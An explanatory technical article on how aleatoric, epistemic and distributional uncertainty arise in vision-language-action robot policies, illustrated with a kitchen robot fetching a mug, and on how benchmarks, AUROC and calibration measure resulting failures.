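# Kinds of uncertainty in vision-language-action robot policies and the safety failures they lead to

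## How a vision-language-action policy produces actions and how its failures are measured

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's own state (joint angles, gripper position) to robot actions. In robotics, a policy is any rule that picks an action based on an observation. Most developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The same network can then fold a shirt or load a sink, depending on the instruction.

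A vision-language-action policy outputs an action for every input, even when the right action is uncertain. The uncertainty is aleatoric when the outcome is random or the instruction is ambiguous, epistemic when the training data do not determine the right action, and distributional when the situation differs from those in the training data.

The owner of a one-armed kitchen robot tells it to "put the mug by the sink". Two mugs stand on the table, a tall bottle stands between the table and the sink, and another person is working at the counter within the arm's reach. The robot can knock over the bottle or carry the wrong mug. It can also deliver the right mug to the right place but frighten the person on the way.

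### From camera image to movement

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a small policy that takes in images from several cameras, an instruction and the robot's joint readings. It converts these inputs into tokens, the vectors that a transformer network processes. Each camera frame becomes 64 tokens, and the whole joint state becomes one. A vision-language backbone processes all the tokens together, so its output features combine information from the images and the instruction. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a larger policy with a similar layout. It has two image encoders, a projector that converts their output into a form the language model accepts, and a language model with seven billion parameters.

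The last part of the network, the action head, turns features into numbers that motors can follow. OpenVLA outputs seven per time step, with three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence, uses 18 or 19 numbers to control two arms, a wheeled base and a torso lift. It sends these numbers as targets to simple controllers 50 times a second, with no additional trajectory planning or collision detection (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*). If the mug robot worked this way and the network output a path through the bottle, no later planning stage would correct it.

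Many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot typically runs the whole chunk before the policy receives a new observation. Shukor and colleagues point out that the robot acts open-loop during this time, meaning that new camera images don't affect what it does. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) ran chunks of 25 actions at 25 actions per second on a real two-armed robot, so each chunk lasted one second. If the person at the counter reaches for the tap just after such a chunk begins, the arm keeps to its old path for the rest of that second.

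Computing time can add to the delay. *AdaVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 takes about 950 milliseconds to produce one chunk on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to mount on a robot. Some designs compute a new chunk at every time step and blend the overlapping parts, so the policy uses new images sooner, but this keeps the processor running constantly. Shukor and colleagues instead separate prediction from execution, so the robot can keep moving while the network computes the next chunk.

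### Three kinds of action head

OpenVLA predicts an action as a sequence of seven tokens, one for each number in the action, just as a language model predicts text. It divides each number's usual range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins, and each bin has a token in the language model's vocabulary. For each token it predicts, a softmax (a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one) gives a probability for every bin, which can be read directly. With two mugs in reach, the model might assign 50% to one bin for sideways motion and 45% to another. The probability of the whole action is the product of the seven tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

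Training fits the probability of each bin to the choices of the people who demonstrated the task, so 95% on a bin is the estimated chance that a demonstrator would have moved that way. It doesn't mean that the mug has a 95% chance of arriving.

Predicting tokens in sequence is slow. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a consumer graphics card, and predicting chunks of actions this way would multiply the work. Kim and colleagues therefore built OpenVLA-OFT, which replaces the token output with a regression head, a small network that maps the features directly to continuous values for the whole chunk in one pass. Training minimises the average absolute difference between these values and the demonstrated ones. In simulation, the regression head succeeded about as often as a diffusion head, which builds actions by removing noise over many steps. The regression head took 0.07 seconds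 per chunk, compared with 1.9 seconds for 50-step diffusion.

The drawback is that a regression head outputs only values, with no probability or spread, and the same observation always yields the same chunk. Kim and colleagues add that it tends towards the "median mode" of the demonstrations and may struggle where several actions are valid. If some demonstrators steered left of the bottle and others right, one set of values cannot represent both routes.

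Flow matching can. *π0* (2024), the predecessor of π0.5, adds a separate set of weights called the action expert to the backbone, 300 million parameters beside the backbone's 3 billion, and SmolVLA has an action expert too. Training works as follows. Take a demonstrated chunk $A$ and a chunk of random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and draw a straight line between them:

$$A_\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

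A point that travels along this line from noise to action has the constant velocity $A - \varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives a point on the line, the time $\tau$ and the observation features $o$, and training adjusts it to predict that velocity by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A_\tau, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2 .$$

(Some papers write the velocity with the opposite sign.) During operation there is no demonstrated chunk, so the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps (ten in π0.5). For a single number, if the noise is −0.6 and the only demonstrated value is 0.4, the velocity is 1.0, and ten steps of length 0.1 lead from the noise to the demonstrated value. With many demonstrations, the network learns an average velocity at each point, and different draws of noise can end at different actions, such as one to the left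 of the bottle and another to the right.

A flow-matching head defines a probability distribution over actions, and sampling from it takes only a new draw of noise, but computing the probability of a particular chunk is harder. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* that the calculation is possible in principle but requires tracking how much the velocity field spreads or squeezes neighbouring points at every step, which takes too much computation in high dimensions. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treat both regression and flow-based policies as offering no explicit predictive probability. Of the three heads, only the discrete-token head provides one directly.

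π0.5 is a partial exception. Before it generates movements it writes a short subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then works from the subtask without the original instruction. Black and colleagues write this as a product,

$$\pi_\theta(A, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(A \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell),$$

with $\ell$ for the instruction, $\hat\ell$ for the subtask and $o$ here for the observation. The subtask consists of ordinary text tokens, so its probability is readable. If the subtask names one of the two mugs, doubt about which mug the owner meant could show up there, while doubt about how to grasp the mug would sit in the flow, out of direct view.

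### Learning from demonstrations

VLA policies typically learn by imitation, also called behaviour cloning. People steer robots through tasks while a computer records observations and actions. Training then raises the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action given the recorded observation or, with regression and flow matching, reduces the error measures above. OpenVLA's training set holds 970,000 such recordings. π0.5 trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, but many more of its training examples came from other robots and web data.

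This objective has no term for collisions or frightened people, so a policy learns to avoid the bottle only to the extent that demonstrators avoided bottles and the network learned that pattern.

Unlike an image classifier's labels, an imitation policy's actions affect its next input, because they change the scene the cameras record. If the gripper clips a mug and pushes it five centimetres, the next image may show the mug where no demonstrator ever had to grasp one, and errors can compound from there. Kim and colleagues report that one policy, RDT-1B, missed a bowl and kept pouring ingredients into empty space, which they attribute to over-reliance on joint readings relative to camera images. They also describe a better response by π0, which missed a green pepper and tried the grasp again.

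How developers select demonstrations may matter here. Kim and colleagues removed unsuccessful demonstrations for their main simulation comparisons, and Black and colleagues kept only successful robot episodes below a length limit in the second stage of training. Both choices give cleaner examples, but a length limit probably also discards some episodes in which the operator fumbled and recovered, from which a robot could learn what to do after a slip.

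### What LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO vary

Much of the evidence on VLA failures comes from *LIBERO* (2023), a family of simulated tests designed to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. VLA researchers adopted it as a standard benchmark and mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout, LIBERO-Object varies which object the arm must move, LIBERO-Goal varies the goal while keeping the objects and layout fixed, and LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10) contains longer tasks. LIBERO-Spatial resembles the scene with the mugs because, as *AxisGuide* (2026) notes, it often includes two identical-looking objects, such as bowls, that differ only in position. But the LIBERO instruction describes where the right bowl is, whereas "put the mug by the sink" leaves the choice of mug open.

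Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, object that the standard test hardly departs from training. The instruction, the objects, the background and the criterion of success all stay the same, and only the starting positions shift a little. A policy can score well by interpolating between demonstrations that it has practically seen. Their extension, LIBERO-PRO, changes the ingredients of a task separately. Applied to the kitchen robot, the changes would look like this:

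| What LIBERO-PRO changes | The same change in the mug task |
|---|---|
| Object attributes (colour, texture, size) | The mugs are red, or larger |
| Starting positions | The mugs stand at the other end of the table |
| Wording of the instruction | "Set the mug down next to the sink" |
| Task (target object or action) | "Put the spoon by the sink" |
| Environment | A different worktop, evening light |

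Researchers do not all run the same LIBERO-PRO tests, so an average in one paper may cover different tests from the average in another. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports results for changes to objects, positions, wording and task, with 200 attempts for each suite and type of change. Lee and Har report results for changes to positions, environment and objects, with 500.

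### Success rates, AUROC and calibration

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, real or simulated. Zhou and colleagues count a rollout as a success if a specified condition on the state of the world holds at some moment before a time limit, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. If the condition for the mug task is "a mug stands by the sink", then a rollout in which the arm sweeps past the person's face and sets the mug down counts as a success. A rollout with the wrong mug also counts, unless the condition specifies which mug. Partly for this reason, Black and colleagues separately measure how often the robot in their kitchen tests selects the object named in the command and how often it puts that object in the right place.

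A measured success rate is also less precise when it comes from fewer rollouts. If a policy truly succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points over 200 rollouts and about 16 points over ten, a common number on real robots.

Success rates measure the policy's performance. The usual measure for a runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot during operation and raises an alarm before or at a failure, is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The monitor gives each rollout a score that should be high when failure is likely. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Suppose the mug robot makes five attempts. Two fail, with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three succeed, with scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one failure and one success. The failure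 at 0.9 outscores all three successes, and the failure at 0.4 outscores two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that successes tend to score higher than failures.

Uncertainty scores change during a rollout, so they must first be reduced to one number per rollout. Lee and Har average the score over a sliding window of five time steps and take the highest average in the rollout. A simulator usually stops a rollout at success but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so failures have more chances for a high peak, and even a meaningless, fluctuating score could come out somewhat above the chance level of 0.5. The peak may also come after the failure has already happened, so Lee and Har also report the time of detection.

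AUROC depends only on ranking, so dividing all five scores by ten leaves it at 0.83. Calibration, in its usual sense, concerns the values themselves, so a score can rank rollouts perfectly and still be badly calibrated. A policy or monitor is well calibrated if about 80% of the rollouts to which it assigns an 80% chance of success do succeed.

Robotics papers also use "calibration" to mean setting the alarm threshold. Lee and Har use a conformal method, which picks the threshold from the ranked scores of known successes, in their case 50 rollouts for each LIBERO suite. If the threshold is the 46th-lowest of 50 scores, about one in ten new successes will trigger a false alarm, provided the new rollouts resemble the old ones. The method does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

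These measures apply to both testing before deployment and monitoring during operation. A tester can set out two mugs and a bottle, run the task 200 times and record every outcome, then move one object and repeat. A monitor, by contrast, has only the images and scores so far from a single rollout whose outcome is still unknown. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that robots in open-ended settings need monitoring as well as testing, because there are too many combinations of tasks and contexts to test in advance.

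## Aleatoric, epistemic and distributional uncertainty defined

On the way to the sink, the kitchen robot has to carry the mug past the bottle on the left or on the right. Suppose the policy gives each side a probability of 50%. It could do so for two reasons. Demonstrators may have gone left as often as right, in which case either route will probably do. Or there may be so few bottles in the training data that it fits "always go left" and "always go right" equally well. Then one of the routes may be bad, and the robot would do better to stop and ask.

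Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide immediately. It matters once the agent can refuse, wait or look for more information, and a robot arm can usually do at least one of these.

### The three definitions

Let $x$ be the policy's input (images, instruction and joint readings), $y$ the action and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations. Suppose the cameras, the possible actions, the type of network and the source of the scenes stay fixed, and only the number of demonstrations grows.

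Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that remains under these conditions. It is the spread of $p(y \mid x)$, the true distribution of demonstrated actions for a given input. The standard example is a coin toss, where even the best model can only give probabilities for heads and tails.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is best, and it shrinks as $\mathcal{D}$ grows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about a coin flip, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty. In another example, which they quote from Kull and Flach, a weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she can give 20% as her best estimate but have too little data to trust it.

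Distributional uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the training data and the inputs during use. Malinin and Gales (2018) named it in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. They describe aleatoric uncertainty as a "known-unknown", because a model can correctly indicate that an input is hard to classify, and distributional uncertainty as an "unknown-unknown", because the input is unfamiliar to the model. Since the mismatch concerns the input $x$, it can be present even when every trained version of a policy outputs the same action.

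The term "model uncertainty" has different meanings in this literature. Malinin and Gales use it for uncertainty about a network's weights. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for uncertainty about whether the chosen family of models contains the right one, and call the gap between the learned model and the best one in the family "approximation uncertainty". All three are epistemic. Large neural networks can represent almost any function, so approximation uncertainty, which comes from limited data, is usually the bigger concern.

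### Why one probability is not enough

The probability of heads is 1/2 both for a fair coin and for a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this example to show that averaging over all possible models hides the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

The coins do differ in their joint predictions for two tosses. The fair coin lands heads twice with probability 1/4. For the unknown coin the probability is 1/3, because a first head is evidence of a bias towards heads. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about neural networks. Multiplying separate predictions treats the outcomes as independent, so the product cannot distinguish ambiguity from a lack of data.

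One set of probabilities from one network cannot separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A common remedy is to train several versions of the network separately. Together they form an ensemble, in which each version represents one model that fits the data.

### Splitting the variance and the entropy

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives two ways to divide the total uncertainty. Both treat the network's weights $w$ as uncertain and average over their plausible values, or in practice over the members of an ensemble.

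For a continuous action, such as the hand's sideways position, the law of total variance gives

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x, w]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\big[\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The aleatoric term is the variance that each model predicts, averaged over the models. The epistemic term is the variance of the mean predictions across the models.

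Suppose the safe routes pass 10 cm to the left or right of the bottle, at −10 and +10. If every ensemble member assigns half its probability to each route, every member has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 cm², so the aleatoric term is 100 cm² and the epistemic term is 0. If half the members predict exactly −10 and the other half exactly +10, each member has zero variance but the means have a variance of 100 cm², so the aleatoric term is 0 and the epistemic term is 100 cm². Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots to return to the original units, which gives a total of 10 cm in both cases.

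The formula requires a spread from each ensemble member. Regression heads don't output one, so an ensemble of regression policies gives the epistemic term but not the aleatoric one.

For a choice between discrete options, entropy takes the place of variance. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the variance formula as the regression counterpart of the entropy formula. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is

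$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

measured in bits. A 50/50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain one has 0. For OpenVLA's 256 bins the maximum is 8 bits per number. With $M$ ensemble members and predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the split is

$$\underbrace{H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\Big]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H[p_i]}_{\text{aleatoric}} = \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

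The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average of the members' entropies. The difference is the mutual information between the action and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the right weights by finding out the right action. If all members predict 50/50, watching a demonstrator go left gives no reason to prefer one member over another. If half the members are certain of left and the other half are certain of right, the same observation rules out half the ensemble, which provides 1 bit of information.

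This makes the epistemic term useful for choosing what data to collect. Depeweg and colleagues had a network choose its own training points on three toy problems, based on either the epistemic term or the total uncertainty. On a simulated movement task, the average log-likelihood on new data (higher is better) reached 1.18 with the epistemic term and 0.57 with the total. On a problem where the outcome followed one of two curves at random, the scores were almost the same (−2.04 and −2.06) because total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places.

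Entropy and variance can rank situations differently. A 50/50 split between two neighbouring bins has the same entropy as a 50/50 split between the far-left and far-right bins, even though neighbouring bins produce almost the same arm movement. Variance accounts for the distance between bins, but it measures spread around a mean, and the mean of two well-separated routes around the bottle passes through the bottle.

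### Left or right round the bottle

The table applies the entropy formula to four ensembles that face the bottle. All values are in bits.

| Probability of going left | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% from every member | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% from half the members, 0% from the rest | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% from half the members, 10% from the rest | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
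| 99% from every member, in an unfamiliar scene | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the top three rows, the average prediction is 50% left, so the total is always 1 bit and only the split differs. A robot given only the total could not tell these ensembles apart.

In the bottom row, the total is

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 .$$

Every member has the same entropy as the average, so the epistemic term is zero. Suppose the space to the left of the bottle was free in every demonstration, but an open laptop now lies there. If all members still assign 99% probability to going left, the arm carries a full mug over the laptop while the aleatoric and epistemic terms both stay near zero. If the mug spills, this is a confident failure, meaning one during which the uncertainty scores in use stay low.

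*Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) cites work showing that networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit, make over-confident predictions even far from their training data. An ensemble might still catch the problem if its members disagree there. Malinin and Gales explain that designers of such methods hope the predictions will agree near the training data and grow more diverse further away, but that this is hard to guarantee for deep networks. The bottom row shows what happens when the predictions don't grow more diverse. The formula can't correct for this, since it can only split the uncertainty that the members' predictions contain.

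### The three-part formula

Malinin and Gales start from the usual Bayesian account, in which a prediction combines aleatoric uncertainty, given the weights, with uncertainty about the weights. They then insert a middle layer:

$$P(\omega_c \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \iint \underbrace{p(\omega_c \mid \mu)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\mu \mid x^*, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}_{\text{model}}\; d\mu\, d\theta .$$

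They work with classification, so the options here are "left" and "right".

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bottle example |
|---|---|---|
| $\omega_c$ | One of the possible classes | "Left" |
| $x^*$ | The new input | The current camera images and instruction |
| $\mathcal{D}$ | The training data | The recorded demonstrations |
| $\theta$ | The network's weights | One possible trained policy |
| $\mu$ | A list of class probabilities | (0.5, 0.5) or (0.99, 0.01) |
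| $p(\omega_c \mid \mu)$ | The probability of the class, given the list | 0.5 for "left" if $\mu$ = (0.5, 0.5) |
| $p(\mu \mid x^*, \theta)$ | How likely each list is, for this input and these weights | Narrow for familiar scenes, broad for unfamiliar ones |
| $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ | How plausible the weights are after training | Broad if few demonstrations exist |
| $P(\omega_c \mid x^*, \mathcal{D})$ | The final prediction | The overall probability of "left" |

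The formula can be read as three random draws. The first draw picks a set of weights that fits the demonstrations. For the current scene, these weights define a distribution over lists of probabilities, and the second draw picks one list, say (0.7, 0.3). The third draw uses that list and picks "left" with probability 0.7. The double integral averages over all possible draws of weights and lists.

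The middle layer distinguishes two situations that both give a final prediction of 50% left. In a familiar scene where demonstrators split evenly, the distribution over lists should have a narrow peak at (0.5, 0.5). In an unfamiliar scene, it should be flat, so that (0.99, 0.01) is as likely as (0.5, 0.5).

A Prior Network outputs this distribution over lists directly. Malinin and Gales use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities with one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum makes the peak narrower. With parameters (50, 50), the prediction is 50% left, and the entropy splits into about 0.99 bit of data uncertainty and 0.01 bit of distributional uncertainty. With (1, 1), where the distribution is flat, the prediction is still 50% left, but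 the amounts are 0.72 and 0.28 bit. So even with no information about the scene, most of the entropy counts as data uncertainty. Differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution itself is, separates the two cases more clearly. It is about −2.3 bits for (50, 50) and 0 for (1, 1).

The model is trained to output a narrow distribution around the correct class for familiar inputs and a flat distribution for unfamiliar ones. Malinin and Gales suggest generating the unfamiliar examples artificially or taking them from another dataset. A kitchen robot's developers could include pictures of other kitchens, but they would have to guess which kinds of unfamiliar input matter.

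Prior Networks worked well on small image datasets. One test was to separate handwritten digits, which the network was trained on, from characters of other alphabets. On clean images, an ordinary network's entropy was already nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.988 for ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Malinin and Gales then made the digits ambiguous by adding heavy noise during both training and testing. The ordinary network's AUROC dropped to 0.584. Mutual information from repeated runs of a network with random units switched off reached 0.791, and the Prior Network's differential entropy reached 0.998. The advantage of measuring distributional uncertainty separately therefore appeared when aleatoric uncertainty was also high. These results come from image classifiers with ten classes, which are very different from a robot policy that outputs chunks of continuous movement.

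To keep the computation manageable in their experiments, Malinin and Gales also replaced the distribution over weights with a single trained set, which removes the model term from the formula.

### Two kinds or three

Bayesian statistics does not treat distributional uncertainty as a separate kind. Where there are no demonstrations, many models fit the data equally well but can make different predictions, so an unfamiliar scene has high epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales acknowledge this but still separate distributional from epistemic uncertainty, partly because different sources of uncertainty may call for different responses. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats distributional uncertainty as an optional further division that depends on the method in use.

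A year later, Malinin and Gales (2019) merged the epistemic and distributional categories. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* uses both words as other names for "knowledge uncertainty", and measures it with essentially the same mutual information that their earlier paper had labelled distributional. Merging the names made little difference for them, since a network with one fixed set of weights has no separate model term to report.

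The opposite proposal comes from Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They want a third kind, "domain" uncertainty, beside the epistemic and the aleatoric, and they base it on the identity

$$p(x, y \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\; p(x \mid \mathcal{D}) .$$

The usual uncertainty measures use only $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$, the prediction for a given input. The other factor, $p(x \mid \mathcal{D})$, measures how plausible the input is given the training data. In the scene with the laptop, $p(x \mid \mathcal{D})$ could be very low even though every ensemble member assigns 99% probability to left.

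Part of the disagreement is about which kind of uncertainty a given number measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe methods that estimate the density of training inputs and treat low density as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty. But epistemic uncertainty is not always highest where training data are scarcest, as Depeweg and colleagues found in the movement task. Their simulated agent moved on a square plane and gathered 7,500 steps of data by random exploration. Data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, yet epistemic uncertainty was highest in the top right. The agent bounced off the bottom edge but returned to the bottom when it crossed the top edge, so the behaviour at the top was harder to learn and needed more data.

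A purple tablecloth in the kitchen might never have appeared in training, yet every model that fits the training data handles it correctly. Conversely, a two-handled mug might appear in one in a thousand scenes both in training and in use. The distribution has not shifted, but the models may disagree about how to grasp the mug because only a handful of demonstrations include it.

Merging distributional and epistemic uncertainty is probably good enough for deciding what data to collect. Malinin and Gales recommend collecting training data from the unfamiliar distribution, which would also reduce epistemic uncertainty. The distinction is more useful for a runtime monitor, because a check of the input can raise an alarm even when the ensemble agrees on a wrong action. Whether current estimators can distinguish the two is an empirical question.

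A check of the input can miss a distribution shift that changes the right action for a given input. If the rubber pads on the gripper wear smooth, the camera images may look just like the training images, so $p(x \mid \mathcal{D})$ stays high even though the old grasp no longer holds the mug. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare such changes to someone swapping a coin between tosses. Anyone who cannot rule out a swap will find it hard even to assess the uncertainty.

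### How a second camera changes the label

Textbooks define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. Suppose a glass stands behind the bottle, to the left or the right, where the robot's only camera cannot see it. The demonstrators could see it and always steered to the free side, so the same image is paired with "left" in half the recordings and "right" in the other half. More recordings from this camera would not change that split, so the 1 bit of uncertainty is aleatoric.

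If we add a second camera that can see behind the bottle, the two images together determine the correct side, and the aleatoric uncertainty drops to zero. But the policy has no training data from the new camera yet, so its epistemic uncertainty goes up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra input features generally tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. They conclude that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the inputs, the outputs, the family of models and the process that produces the data.

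*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), written for engineers who analyse structural risk, makes the label depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) otherwise. On this view, uncertainty about the glass behind the bottle might change from aleatoric to epistemic when an engineer thinks of adding a camera. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-way split has conflated several distinct concepts. It treats reducibility as something to measure relative to specific new data.

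The phrase "more training data of the same kind" avoids most of this problem because it assumes the cameras stay the same. We can then call the uncertainty about the glass aleatoric for a one-camera robot without claiming that it is irreducible in every sense.

The label can also determine what data to collect. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) presents a classification algorithm that builds, for each new case, a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. If the set has one class, the algorithm accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it compares the two uncertainties. If epistemic uncertainty is at least as large, it adds labelled training examples similar to the case. If aleatoric uncertainty is larger, it requests another type of input, such as laboratory tests to supplement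 a patient's medical record. It then retrains or switches models and tries again. If several classes remain after the last type of input, it gives no reliable prediction. For the mug robot, the corresponding choice would be between recording more demonstrations and installing the camera. The comparison assumes that the two numbers are on the same scale and equally important, which Hoarau and colleagues consider a reasonable default.

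PNNL, a United States national laboratory, examined the same ambiguity in a report on nuclear safety by testing whether a study's conclusions change when analysts move an uncertain quantity from one category to the other. If the conclusions stay the same, the label hardly matters. It matters a lot in the kitchen example, because the wrong label would lead the developers to record a million useless demonstrations.

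### The policy's uncertainty and the tester's

The uncertainty discussed so far is about the robot's next action, but a person testing the robot wants to know how often it fails.

Suppose the tester runs the mug task 20 times under the same conditions and sees two failures. The best estimate of the failure rate is 10%, but the exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With 20 failures in 200 rollouts, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 6% to 15%. The tester's uncertainty about the failure rate is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses in the same way. The outcome of the next rollout remains random even if the tester knows the failure rate precisely.

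More rollouts reduce the tester's uncertainty but not the policy's, because they don't change its weights. Training on more demonstrations can reduce the policy's epistemic uncertainty, but it produces a new policy that the old test results may not describe. A policy's entropy also doesn't show how often it fails. A policy that splits evenly between two safe routes has an entropy of 1 bit and may never fail. If a policy puts 99% on left and hits the laptop in all 200 rollouts, its entropy is 0.08 bit, and the tester is almost sure that it fails nearly every time.

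The failure rate is also an average over scenes, while the policy's entropy is computed for a single input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a patient who wants to know how reliable a diagnosis is in her own case, whatever the test's average accuracy. Similarly, the person at the counter needs to know how likely the robot is to fail in that scene. A failure rate of 2% over all kitchen scenes could come from a 2% rate in each scene, or from certain failure in the one scene in fifty where someone is standing at the counter and no failures in the others.

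To turn scene-by-scene results into an overall rate, the tester needs to know how often each scene occurs. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) note in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that aleatory and epistemic uncertainty often coexist and interact in engineering. They point out that wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so the model of the randomness is itself uncertain. A tester who watches a kitchen for a week to count how often people are at the counter has the same problem. The count may be too low by chance, or the household may have visitors the following week. Watching for longer under the same conditions makes only the first error less likely.

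## Aleatoric uncertainty: random outcomes, varied demonstrations and ambiguous instructions

Even after unlimited demonstrations, the kitchen robot would face some uncertainty on the way to the sink. Its camera images are noisy, the mug can slip in the gripper, the demonstrators took different routes past the bottle, and the owner didn't say which mug to take.

### Noisy cameras and hidden objects

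Camera noise makes two images of the same mug, taken a moment apart, differ slightly in their pixels. If the noise leaves the handle's position uncertain by 2 mm, more demonstrations from the same camera won't reduce that uncertainty. An object that blocks the view creates more uncertainty. With the glass behind the bottle, for example, a robot with one camera has to guess which side is free.

*RobustVLA* (2025) models five kinds of noise in a robot's actions. It attributes random jitter to causes such as thermal noise in sensors, tiny vibrations and irregular motor responses, and it represents worn motors by a constant offset. Only the jitter is aleatoric in the sense used here, because recalibration would correct a constant offset, such as a joint that always stops 5 mm short.

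Noise that first appears after training is a distribution shift, even if it is random. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, added mild noise to both camera images of a SmolVLA policy, and its success rate did not fall. They also hid 75% of the target object from the main camera. On these scenes, a second policy trained on the same demonstrations with occlusions and other changes mixed in succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the original. Training on blocked images can't restore the hidden pixels, but some of the 9-point difference may be chance, because the test used three training runs and ten starting scenes per task.

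### Contacts that turn out differently

When the gripper closes on the handle, whether the mug slips can depend on a fraction of a millimetre. Suppose demonstrators closed the gripper in the same way in 100 recordings, and the mug slipped in 20 of them. A policy trained on these recordings can assign all its probability to one action while the outcome remains random. The distribution $p(y \mid x)$ describes actions, so its entropy is zero here, and no measure of spread in the actions can predict the slip.

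Keller and colleagues measured how much outcomes vary when the starting scene stays the same. They ran SmolVLA three times from each of 500 scenes, 50 for each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. After ten rounds of extra demonstrations and training, 44% of the variance in success lay between repeated runs from the same scene. Another 27–37% lay between tasks, and 20–25% between scenes of the same task. The 44% includes the effect of the fresh noise the policy drew for its actions in every run, as well as any randomness from contact. Whatever its source, this variance limits how well a score computed from the first image can predict failure, since if a scene leads to success half the time, the score can't distinguish the runs that will fail from those that will succeed.

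### Demonstrators who choose different routes

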